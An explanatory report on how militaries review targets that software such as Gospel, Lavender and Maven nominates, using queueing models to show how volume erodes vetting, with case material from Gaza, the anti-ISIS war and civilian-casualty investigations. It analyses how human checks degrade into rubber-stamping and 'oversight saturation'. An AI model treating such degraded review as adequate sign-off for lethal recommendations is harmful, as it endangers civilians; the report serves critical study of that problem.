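# Human Review of Military Targets When Automated Tools Nominate Them at Scale

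## How a target is nominated, checked and approved

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, checks the choice and matches a weapon to it. Software now does much of the searching, nearly all of which analysts once did themselves. Israel in Gaza since 2023, and the United States in the 2026 war on Iran, have used decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend targets or actions while a person formally decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gives the official position in a clip shown in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! broadcast interview. He says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days down to seconds.

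Before that final decision, a target is nominated, then vetted, then validated. Nomination means proposing a person, place or object for attack. Vetting means checking that the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate and current. Validation means checking that the target serves the commander's objectives and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) permit an attack. Review here means vetting and validation together. The terms nomination, vetting and validation come from US joint doctrine, the common rulebook of the American services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives the fullest public account of the process. The sequence below is American, as Israel's forces have their own procedures.

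### A warehouse, step by step

In an invented example, satellite pictures taken over ten days show covered lorries arriving after dark at a two-storey grain warehouse on the edge of a town.

An intelligence analyst notices the lorries and proposes the warehouse as a possible target. Someone opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the imagery, intelligence, planning notes and legal notes. A targeteer, the US term for a specialist trained to guide this process, then tries to work out what the building does for the enemy. If it belongs to the chain that supplies rockets to launch crews, the targeteer asks how much its loss would disrupt the chain and how soon the enemy could replace it. Many things can end the nomination at this stage, such as finding that the lorries are carrying grain or that the warehouse is on the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools, embassies,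 religious sites and other places that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack.

If the folder reaches the required level of detail and passes the command's own quality control, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidate targets. Analysts at national intelligence agencies, outside the command that wants the strike, then vet the target by checking whether the warehouse is what the folder describes. They can point out that it also has a civilian use, or that the command would learn more from watching it than from bombing it.

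The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this check optional. A commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against vetting every target because doing so "significantly strains" the agencies and draws effort away from the risky cases. An unfavourable answer is meant to make the uncertainty plain and does not bind the commander. Elsewhere the same publication describes planned targets as "properly vetted and validated", which seems inconsistent with an optional step. It probably means that the command checks every folder in-house and sends only some of them out. So in 2018, well before the wars in Gaza and Iran, the US military was already limiting its use of the check done furthest from the people who want the strike, because it lacked analysts.

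Validation is required. A target validation board, or a similar body inside the command, considers whether attacking the warehouse would advance the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it. A military lawyer, known as a staff judge advocate, conducts the legal review and advises the commander and staff. The board can reject the warehouse, validate it without conditions, or validate it with conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a requirement to consult another agency first.

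Planners then choose a weapon. Trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian property. If the expected harm exceeds the region's limit, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the decision may not rest on a casualty figure alone.

The warehouse then needs a place in the schedule. The head of the air, land or naval forces puts it forward for attack in a given period. Doctrine also calls this step "nomination", but from here on the word means only the original proposal. Staff merge these requests into one ranked list. The list may hold more targets than the available aircraft and munitions can reach, so staff draw a cut line where those resources are likely to run out. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, approves,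 rejects or changes the list. If the warehouse is below the line, the attack on it will probably be delayed. The 2018 process therefore already had a queue, which formed after the checking because weapons were scarcer than approved targets.

An approved target may still not be struck. Before the strike, planners recheck whether the warehouse still matters and whether they have its location right. If a long time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to object. An aircrew or controller who cannot confirm what the building is can also stop the attack.

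The US military still teaches this sequence. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers nomination, vetting, validation and prioritisation in a one-hour lesson, with an hour each for the law of war and collateral damage estimation. The course lasts ten training days, has thirty places and includes 19 hours of practical exercises. Other courses exist, so the number of US reviewers can't be inferred from this one, but it gives some idea of how much training a new reviewer needs.

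### When the target will not wait

The warehouse has so far gone through deliberate targeting, in which staff plan the attack in advance. If a drone operator instead saw a crew drive a rocket launcher into the warehouse, and nobody had a folder on the building, staff would use dynamic targeting. This process handles targets that staff found too late, or did not select in time, for the planned cycle, and it usually runs within the current 24 hours.

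Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the target is a launcher, for example, sensors detect it (find), confirm what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and keep watching it (track). Staff then validate it as a target, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and clear the airspace (target), and they may do several of these at once. Forces then attack the launcher (engage) and make an initial assessment of the damage (assess).

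On paper, all the checks still apply when a target must be struck quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence, but concede that staff may know the target in less detail before they strike it. The target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, so much depends on someone's hurried judgement of what is enough. Where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, coordination and approval may shrink much further. For targets that the joint force commander has singled out as urgent, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction, the commander may accept a higher risk to civilians in order to strike sooner.

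Most targeting software serves this quicker path. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that Israel's Gospel and the Pentagon's Project Maven largely follow the find-fix-track model.

### What the law asks for

Validation rests on a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a building that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is in military use, it is presumed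 not to be. That presumption would arguably cover the grain warehouse too.

How much checking the treaty requires depends largely on the word "feasible". When Britain and several other states joined the treaty, they declared that the word means whatever is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. The treaty sets no minimum review time or number of analysts. An officer with hundreds of nominations waiting could argue that circumstances allowed only a brief look at each. A critic could reply that the command created those circumstances when it chose how many targets to take on, and could have taken on fewer. The treaty does not expressly settle this disagreement.

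More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law still binds these states to much of what the Protocol requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the duty to verify binds every party to an armed conflict, and both the United States and Israel accept a customary duty to take feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The US Department of Defense long denied that it was part of customary law. In July 2023 the department revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

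### Where the software comes in

Gospel, an Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The Israeli military has described it as a way to produce targets at a fast pace. By the military's account, the software extracts up-to-date intelligence and passes a recommendation to an analyst, who makes a separate identification. For the warehouse, Gospel would speed up the detection, the proposal and the assembly of part of the folder.

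Lavender, another Israeli system, deals with people. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024 said that it scored Gaza's residents on how likely each was to belong to an armed group, and that high scorers became candidates for attack. The Israeli military disputes this and says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to strike. By the officers' account, Lavender automates identification and nomination, whereas by the military's account it speeds up an analyst's research and the analyst still does the nominating.

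The American Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by training software to pick out objects in drone footage. It combines satellite, drone and other data on one map, flags possible targets, and moves each one through a shared workflow towards weapon selection and a strike. This speeds up finding and nominating targets, as well as handovers between desks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon has confirmed using Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven for targeting.

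*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional case to show how such tools can feed into one another. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, made it with the AI Now Institute and released it in July 2026. It divides an attack into six stages: data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. Algorithms first flag unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone then enters the area and sends a text message, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol, and the system matches the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man. His risk score is seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for counting as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts and movements, skips the rest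 of the evidence and confirms the score. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone, whose software identifies crates and "military-aged males". The analyst recommends a strike before the trucks can leave.

The case is invented, so it can show how errors might build up but not how often they do. The three minutes are invented too, though Israeli officers have described real reviews in Gaza that took seconds. The case illustrates well how little the later evidence adds. The score seems to corroborate the text message, but the analyst is looking at Christo's score only because of a translation that nobody checked. Compared with US doctrine, the story reduces vetting to those three minutes and validation to a quick signature, and no outside agency sees the file. The deadline comes from urgency alone, since the algorithms had flagged only twelve sites in a month. A long queue would put the same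 pressure on the analyst even without an emergency.

Airwars attributes the analyst's acceptance of the score partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. At the extreme, review becomes rubber-stamping: a person formally approves each target but would almost never go against the machine's recommendation. Khlaaf argues that there is then only a superficial difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. That follows if reviewers almost always agree because they don't check enough, but whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between units. In Khlaaf's own example, someone did catch the machine's error. Citing an Associated Press investigation, Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that Israeli software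 had mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" and put people on a target list as a result.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which kind of review took place. A US airstrike in February 2024 killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to a commentary from Newcastle University (2026), a senior US official said at the time that AI had helped pick the targets, but the military now says it cannot tell which individual strikes involved AI. Khlaaf says it is also unclear whether AI played a part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

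Reviewing is harder to automate than nominating, and many officers do not want to automate it. Crifasi, who favors faster targeting, argues in the Modern War Institute article that software should assist people with rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity, not replace them. Crifasi also reports that a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* rejected one common technique, the random forest, because it could not explain its targeting solutions, and a commander answerable for the attack needs an explanation. Airwars lists random forests among the methods militaries use to identify enemy fighters from their contacts. If both are right, some nominations reach the reviewer with a score but no reasons, and checking them properly takes longer than checking an analyst's proposal.

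Software can help reviewers by pulling the evidence together, estimating blast effects and sending a file to the next stage in seconds. But a person still has to read the file critically. If a command installs nominating software without adding analysts and lawyers, each of the existing ones has more files to review in the same working day.

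## How the number of nominations sets the time for each target

Each extra nomination either takes review time from the others or has to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats this as a matter of arrival rate (how many nominations come in each day), the number of reviewers and their hours, and the minutes a reviewer needs to check one target to the required standard. Together these give utilisation, the share of review capacity that incoming nominations use up:

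utilisation = (nominations per day × minutes per target) ÷ (reviewers × minutes each works per day)

When reviews require more than 100 percent of the reviewers' available time, the backlog grows every day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same limit to patent offices, courts and academic journals that receive large numbers of AI-written submissions. If volume multiplied by time per item exceeds the reviewers' time, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review.

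Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations a day and has 100 analysts to vet them and 10 lawyers to do the legal part of validation. If everyone works twelve hours a day and each nomination goes to one analyst and one lawyer, the analysts have a total of 72,000 minutes, or 72 per target, and the lawyers have 7,200, or 7.2 per target.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a proper vetting takes 60 minutes and a proper legal review takes 10. The analysts can then handle 1,200 targets a day, so their utilisation is 83 percent. The lawyers can handle only 720, so their utilisation is 139 percent and their backlog grows by 280 files a day. Adding analysts would help only if they rejected more nominations, because the lawyers could still review only 720 files a day. If the analysts rejected 30 percent of nominations, the lawyers would receive 700 files a day and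 could just keep up. If the analysts hurry and reject almost nothing, the lawyers' queue gets longer.

If nominations double to 2,000 and the staff stays the same, the analysts have 36 minutes per target and the lawyers have 3.6. Reviewing every target to the old standards would take 167 percent of the analysts' available time and 278 percent of the lawyers'.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

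A commander can't run the review staff at 99 percent of capacity without delays, because nominations arrive in bunches and some files take far longer than others. A lawyer with nothing to do at four in the morning can't save that hour for the afternoon. The closer the average load is to capacity, the fewer spare hours remain to clear one bunch before the next arrives.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for this in their model of people who check AI output. For a single reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, it is:

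average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here v measures how uneven the review times are. It equals their variance divided by the square of their average, and is zero if every review takes equally long. If one lawyer's reviews average 10 minutes and v is 1, the average file waits 10 minutes at 50 percent utilisation, 40 minutes at 80 percent, 90 minutes at 90 percent and more than 16 hours at 99 percent. Files would wait much less at the same utilisation if ten lawyers shared one pile, but waits would still rise steeply near 100 percent.

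Review times in targeting seem to vary widely. The Washington Post reported, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Israeli analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender.

Little's law links the wait to the size of the pile. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, present it as a relation between two things that managers want to know, the average number of items in a system and the average time each spends there:

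files in the system = arrivals per day × average days in the system

If 1,000 nominations arrive each day and the average file takes three days to reach a decision, an average of 3,000 files are open at any time. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any number of reviewers and any order of work, provided the system is in a steady state (Wu, 2024). A commander can also use it to calculate how long decisions take. With 3,000 files open and a steady 500 decisions a day, the average file waits six days for a decision.

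A rocket launcher can move overnight, so its recorded location may be wrong after a six-day wait. Delay also adds work, because reviewers may have to vet an old file again, which leaves them less time for new ones.

### From fifty targets a year to a hundred a day

In Ynetnews' 2023 interview *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi described how software raised the rate at which targets were nominated. He recalled that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. During the May 2021 operation there, he said, an AI-driven "machine" produced 100 new targets a day, and the military attacked half of them.

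That is a 730-fold rise, but it compares an ordinary year with the peak of an eleven-day war, when any intelligence service would search harder. While still in office, Kochavi claimed a smaller increase. The news agency JNS reported him as saying that the military now found as many targets in a month or two, depending on the arena, as it once found in a year, which is a six- to twelvefold rise. The smaller rise is probably the better guide to how the software affects a steady workload, and the 730-fold rise to what reviewers face when a war starts.

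Neither figure shows that review broke down. Kochavi described the targeting directorate as having hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them had vetted targets for twelve hours a day, each of the day's 100 targets would have received 24 hours of staff time. With ten vetters, each target would have received 72 minutes. Kochavi did not say how many people vetted targets, and without that number the arrival rate is weak evidence of how thorough the vetting was.

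Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, 8200, in 2021, had already argued for such a machine in *The Human-Machine Team*, published under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. (2021). He asks readers to imagine 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of it. Thousands of investigators would need years to prepare that many by hand, and within weeks or months nobody could know which were still relevant. Sariel identifies a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them, and further bottlenecks in processing the data and connecting intelligence to the forces that fire.

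Software speeds up the search for targets. The book is much vaguer about approval, which it describes as a mutual decision that people and machines reach by learning together. That leaves open how long a person should spend on each target. By the invented standards above, 1,500 new targets a day would need 125 analysts and 21 lawyers working at full capacity, which a large army could probably find. Keeping the list of 80,000 targets current would be harder. If each target goes out of date after a month, this takes about 2,700 checks a day, or more than 220 analysts. Sariel expects software to help with that too, by working out in real time which targets are still relevant.

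### What a command can do when capacity runs out

A command whose nominations exceed its review capacity has eight main options, and it can combine them:

- Let targets wait. Each still gets its full check, but the intelligence ages, and some targets will have moved or gone out of military use by the time of the strike.
- Discard some unread. The rest get a proper review. The command loses real targets without knowing which, and the fighters among them remain free to attack.
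- Add staff. Recruits need training, experienced reviewers must leave the queue to train them, and people who speak the right dialect may be scarce.
- Spend less time on each target. The catch rate, the share of false positives that review finds and rejects, is likely to fall.
- Lower the standard of evidence, for example by accepting one source where the rule asked for two. Reviewers may work as carefully as before, but they lose the source that might have contradicted the first.
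- Approve in batches, so that one decision covers everyone above a certain score. Nobody reads the individual file, so nobody notices that a suspect bought his phone second-hand.
- Delegate approval to more junior officers. This adds approvers overnight, but they usually have less experience, and standards may drift apart between units.
- Automate the check. Software can get through almost any volume, but a program that draws on the same data as the nominating software will tend to repeat its mistakes, and somebody still has to test the checker.

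When commanders wait, discard nominations or hire reviewers, they quickly see the drawbacks in late strikes, lost targets and unfilled posts. Shorter checks or weaker evidence lead to more mistaken approvals, many of which may never come to light. Naito points out that institutions can respond only to the errors they detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for machine activity that outpaces the people overseeing it, and warns that this can begin long before any visible failure. A commander under pressure therefore has a reason to prefer shortening checks or accepting weaker evidence.

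Hiring also has to keep pace with a growing workload. Naito shows that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, whereas slowing the growth postpones it much longer. That result applies to institutions that anyone can submit to. A command's overload is partly a choice, because the command owns its nominating software and can raise the score needed for a nomination or switch the software off.

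Armies may also use software to reduce their staffs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. An earlier report from the same research centre, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, gave the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision. Some, but not all, of these decisions would be target approvals.

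A longer queue can lead reviewers to check less, even if nobody orders them to hurry. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI output, guesses how likely it is to be wrong, and checks it only if that risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the harm from delaying the rest of the queue, divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the harm from a missed error, so it rises as the queue lengthens. In one of their calculations, the threshold rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent when risky outputs became more common. The reviewer then accepted outputs with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong without checking them, even though more outputs needed checking.

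Raising the threshold for a closer check can be sensible in an office, where missed errors often lead to complaints or repairs and staff learn how serious the errors were. Bombing the wrong house creates no such work for the reviewer, who feels the effects of delay at once but may never hear about the error. The threshold may therefore end up higher than a commander who knew the full consequences would choose.

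Research on medical and other diagnostic services deals with the same trade-off. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, analyse when to run another test, which improves one diagnosis but delays everyone else. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, a laboratory test of such a model, lists diagnosing on little or no information among the rules for managing a busy system efficiently. A targeting staff can't adopt that rule unchanged, because where the law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, a nomination decided on no information has to be rejected.

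Patent examination offers evidence of how having less time affects review. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow examiners through promotions that cut their time per application. As that time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify. Inventors whose US patents were granted after these promotions were also less likely to win patents in Europe and Japan, which suggests that some of the extra grants were mistakes.

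Frakes and Wasserman explain why hurried patent examiners tend to approve applications. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must give reasons to reject it and needs almost none to grant it. The law of war leans against approval, but the work each answer takes probably matters more in practice. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a memo, hurried reviewers will tend to approve. If approval requires the memo, they may reject more or let the file wait.

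### Counting wrongful approvals

A false positive, a nominated target that is not in fact a lawful military one, does harm only if review misses it. The expected number of wrongful approvals is:

wrongful approvals = nominations × false-positive share × (1 − catch rate)

Naito uses the same expression for undetected errors in general. Israeli officers reported an error rate of about 10 percent for Lavender. At that rate, 100 of the 1,000 daily nominations would be false positives, and reviewers who caught 80 of them would wrongly approve the other 20.

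Doubling the nominations doubles that number even if nothing else changes, though something else usually will, because the same staff now has half the time for each file. The number grows further if the extra nominations come from lowering the threshold. Suppose the software scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and nominates everyone who scores at least 90. It nominates 1,000 people a day, 100 of them wrongly. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000. If the score is informative, people who score in the 80s are less likely to be fighters than people who score in the 90s, so perhaps 300 of the added people are false positives. False positives then make up 400 of the 2,000 nominations, or 20 percent, up from 10 percent.

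| Situation | Nominations per day | False-positive share | Minutes per analyst check | Catch rate | Wrongful approvals per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 72 | 80% | 20 |
| Twice the nominations, twice the staff | 2,000 | 10% | 72 | 80% | 40 |
| Twice the nominations, same staff | 2,000 | 10% | 36 | 60% | 80 |
| Twice the nominations through a lower threshold, same staff | 2,000 | 20% | 36 | 60% | 160 |

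The catch rates are invented, and the drop from 80 to 60 percent is a guess at the effect of halving the review time. With these numbers, doubling the nominations multiplies wrongful approvals by eight. If reviewers never reject a genuine target, the share of approved targets that are mistakes rises from about 2 percent to 9 percent.

An Israeli officer told Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the unit lowered its threshold for attack because superiors were shouting for more. At times the military also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The Israeli military denied that any such kill list exists.

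Better software could offset the effect of more nominations. If nominations doubled while the false-positive share halved, wrongful approvals would stay at 20 a day, provided that the catch rate held. The Israeli military made a similar argument to the Washington Post, saying that the better a force can compile information, the more accurate the process becomes. The formula's count of wrongful approvals is also a poor measure of harm. A wrongly approved house may be empty, or the military may never strike it, and a strike on a lawful target can kill the neighbours.

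### When aircraft, bombs or targets run out first

Review limits the number of strikes only if the later steps can handle every target it approves. The American cut line exists for days when there aren't enough aircraft or munitions to strike them all, and according to Kochavi, Israel attacked only half of the new targets in May 2021. Surveillance can also be the limit if a drone has to watch a building for hours before a strike.

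This kind of shortage can help the reviewers. If the command in the example can strike only 500 targets a day and ranks its nominations before reviewing them, it needs to check little more than 500. The analysts would have up to 144 minutes for each and the lawyers up to 14.4, enough for the ten-minute legal review they could not manage before. If the command reviews everything before ranking, about half of the review effort goes into targets it will not strike. But ranking first relies on unchecked information, so a false positive with an alarming file may rank highest.

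A shortage of weapons does not always reduce the number of strikes. Israeli officers told Abraham that guided bombs were scarce and that the military preferred to use unguided ones on suspected junior militants. The strikes continued, and the unguided bombs put everyone else in the targeted buildings in more danger.

Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military seems to have been short of targets. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* relays a report by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea about a meeting on 9 October 2023. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the military was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the military lacked the intelligence for that many, he reportedly replied that he was not interested in targets and wanted houses taken down. The account is second-hand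 and Barnea's sources are unnamed, but it fits the Washington Post's report that the stock of targets ran low and the military turned to Gospel to refill it. When targets are short, reviewers may have no backlog, but they are still under pressure because each rejection can leave an aircraft with nothing to attack.

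## The air war against ISIS: slow approval and the ways around it

The air war that the United States and its allies began against ISIS in August 2014 also started with a shortage of targets, but this time slow review was part of the reason. ISIS had overrun much of northern Iraq within weeks, and the Americans had no ready list of its headquarters, depots and supply routes. Analysts built the list file by file, the files spent weeks in review, and commanders looked for ways to avoid the wait. People did nearly all of this work. Project Maven's first software did not reach the region until the end of 2017, after ISIS had lost Mosul and Raqqa, its two largest cities.

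### Weeks to clear a planned target

For a US Air War College study, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, Beckett (2020) interviewed five officers about the delays. They ranged from lieutenant colonel to major general, and all had seen the campaign's targeting first-hand. Four said that deliberate (planned) targeting could not keep up with the war. One recalled waiting weeks for US Central Command, which ran American operations in the Middle East, to approve the choice of weapons.

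Early in the war, Central Command vetted targets from its headquarters, nearly 7,000 miles from Baghdad. Allied governments then did their own vetting, which added more delay. An officer who served later in the campaign still counted at least seven entities that handled a target during vetting. Another said separate offices each repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the collateral damage estimate.

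If three offices each spend an hour on the same estimate, the target takes three hours of staff time and waits in three queues. The repetition may be justified if the second and third offices catch errors that the first one missed. Beckett calls the vetting redundant but doesn't report how often a later office changed or rejected a file, so readers can't tell whether the extra reviews were wasteful or useful.

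Approval was one bottleneck, but Beckett also blames shortages of intelligence staff and surveillance aircraft. The aircraft were so scarce that generals had to meet to decide who got them. Giving more people the authority to approve strikes would not have fixed either shortage.

Beckett interviewed only five officers, all from the side that wanted the strikes. Beckett also asked them which steps AI could take over, and concluded that it might speed up vetting or even abolish it. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Wasser, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2021), a larger study written at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, also found that approval was slow. It estimates that the deliberate targeting cycle run by the air operations centre in Qatar took four to six weeks. This study also relied heavily on officers who had run the campaign, so the two are not fully independent.

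### Planned Dynamic

Officers got around the cycle with a procedure they called "Planned Dynamic". It came out of the strike cells, operations rooms where controllers, analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers watched drone video and directed aircraft. According to Beckett, it bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours.

Wasser and colleagues describe what is probably the same thing, which they call "deliberate-dynamic". Officers used the term in two ways. Some meant targets that had gone through the whole process in Qatar but had no fixed time of attack, which doctrine allows. Others meant planned targets that the task force or its land headquarters prepared in a few days, outside the Qatar process. The second practice was the real shortcut. The commander of the land headquarters set it up because Iraqi troops and ISIS both moved faster than a six-week cycle.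 Beckett's source for the three-hour figure was that headquarters' deputy commander for air.

Neither study lists the checks that the shortcut left out. Some of the weeks it saved were surely spent with files waiting on desks, and cutting that delay does not reduce accuracy. But drones often filmed planned targets for weeks or months, and a three-hour procedure can use such footage only if it already exists.

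Validation seems to have suffered as well. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, Smith and Rust call the hybrid "dy-liberate" targeting and trace it partly to a perceived demand from senior political and military leaders for more targets. They write that staff proposed single buildings where someone had reported ISIS activity, without systematically analyzing what ISIS depended on. Such a building might be a lawful target but not worth striking. Beckett liked the procedure better and recommended adding it to doctrine as a third type of targeting, once it had proved viable.

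### Moving approval down the ranks

Commanders also shortened the wait by letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes. According to the military historian Benjamin Lambeth's *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), any strike that might kill a significant number of civilians needed approval at Central Command's four-star level for the first year. In September 2015 Central Command passed more of this authority to the three-star general in charge of the task force, who passed it to one-star generals overseeing the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later the next task force commander, Stephen Townsend, gave it to colonels in those cells. Lambeth writes that there were not enough approving officers to cover the whole day and night until then.

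Tactical Directive 1, an order issued in late 2016, delegated strike approval further. Under certain conditions, it let the commander of an advisory unit in the field approve a strike if the unit could direct aircraft itself. Earlier in the war, the same strike had needed approval from a one-star or even a three-star general. Wasser and colleagues found that the strike cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes because they were generally faster than commanders on the ground. The change may have mattered more in Syria. One air controller told the researchers that local forces could not have taken Tabqa and Raqqa without it, because the coalition could not have delivered enough firepower quickly.

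Delegation added approvers but no analysts or drones. It shortened the wait for a decision without giving anyone more time to study the target.

The colonels' authority also can't explain most of the growth in bombing. By Lambeth's figures, the coalition released fewer than 200 weapons in August 2014, 3,227 in November 2015 and more than 3,000 a month by mid-July 2016. The campaign had therefore reached that pace before the colonels received it, though the 2015 delegation may have helped.

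### Talon Anvil and the self-defence rule

A strike in self-defence could skip most of the approval process, because troops under fire can't wait weeks, or even hours, for a targeting board. The US standing rules of engagement let a commander respond to an attack or to "hostile intent", meaning an imminent threat of attack, and they can also cover the defence of allied forces.

In December 2021 the New York Times reported that a secret strike cell in Syria, Talon Anvil, had used this exception routinely. Soldiers from Delta Force, an elite Army unit, ran the cell. The newspaper's sources, mostly anonymous people who had worked with the cell, said it labelled nearly every strike self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. They said sergeants ordered most of the strikes, and that the cell repeatedly killed farmers, children and families fleeing the battle. Larry Lewis, a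 former Pentagon adviser who had seen classified casualty data, told the newspaper that American strikes in Syria killed civilians at ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes, replied in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). Bryant argues that a threat can be imminent even when it is far from the front. A column of gun trucks may be closing in on friendly troops from miles away, or an artillery piece may already have them in range. Bryant also says that a senior officer either approved each strike or delegated the authority to a subordinate commander, so sergeants did not have the final say.

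The rules allow strikes like the ones in Bryant's examples, but that doesn't show whether Talon Anvil kept to such cases. If nearly every strike was logged as self-defence, very few went through the ordinary review. The cell's classified strike logs would show how far each target was from friendly forces and what threat the cell had recorded.

Speaking about the wider air war, Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told the New York Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology, that the military investigates every credible report, and that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. The Pentagon also reinvestigated a 2019 Talon Anvil strike in Syria that had killed dozens of people. In May 2022 it announced that the strike had not violated the law of war or the rules of engagement, but it faulted how the military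 had reported and examined the deaths.

### How investigators counted the civilian dead

The Pentagon's figures for civilian deaths are far lower than the counts by people who visited the bomb sites. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal made the first large comparison in *The Uncounted* (2017), for the New York Times Magazine. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq soon after ISIS left. In three areas they tried to trace every strike, interviewed survivors and gave American analysts the coordinates of 103 strikes. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

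The true rate may have been higher or lower outside these three areas. Crisis Group's *An Accounting for the Uncounted* (2017) accepted that the gap was real but said it could not comment on the precise data. Still, the difference was 31-fold, so a gap would remain even if the figures were well off.

Khan then spent years obtaining the military's own records through information requests and lawsuits. The New York Times published the resulting investigation, the Civilian Casualty Files, which is listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. It draws on 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 credible reports and about three dozen other sites. At 35 of those 60, it found both the exact place of impact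 and people who had been there.

The records and the sites gave different pictures of what had gone wrong:

| Cause | Share of cases in the military's records | Share of incidents at the sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries at those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: taking civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians at or near the target | about 20% | 37% | nearly three-quarters |

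The last column adds up to more than 100 percent because a strike could have several causes. Some of the difference may also come from the nonrandom choice of sites. But the military's method would tend to miss mistaken identity in particular. Its investigators visited a strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. Mostly they watched video, which doesn't show a body under a collapsed roof or what the person did for a living.

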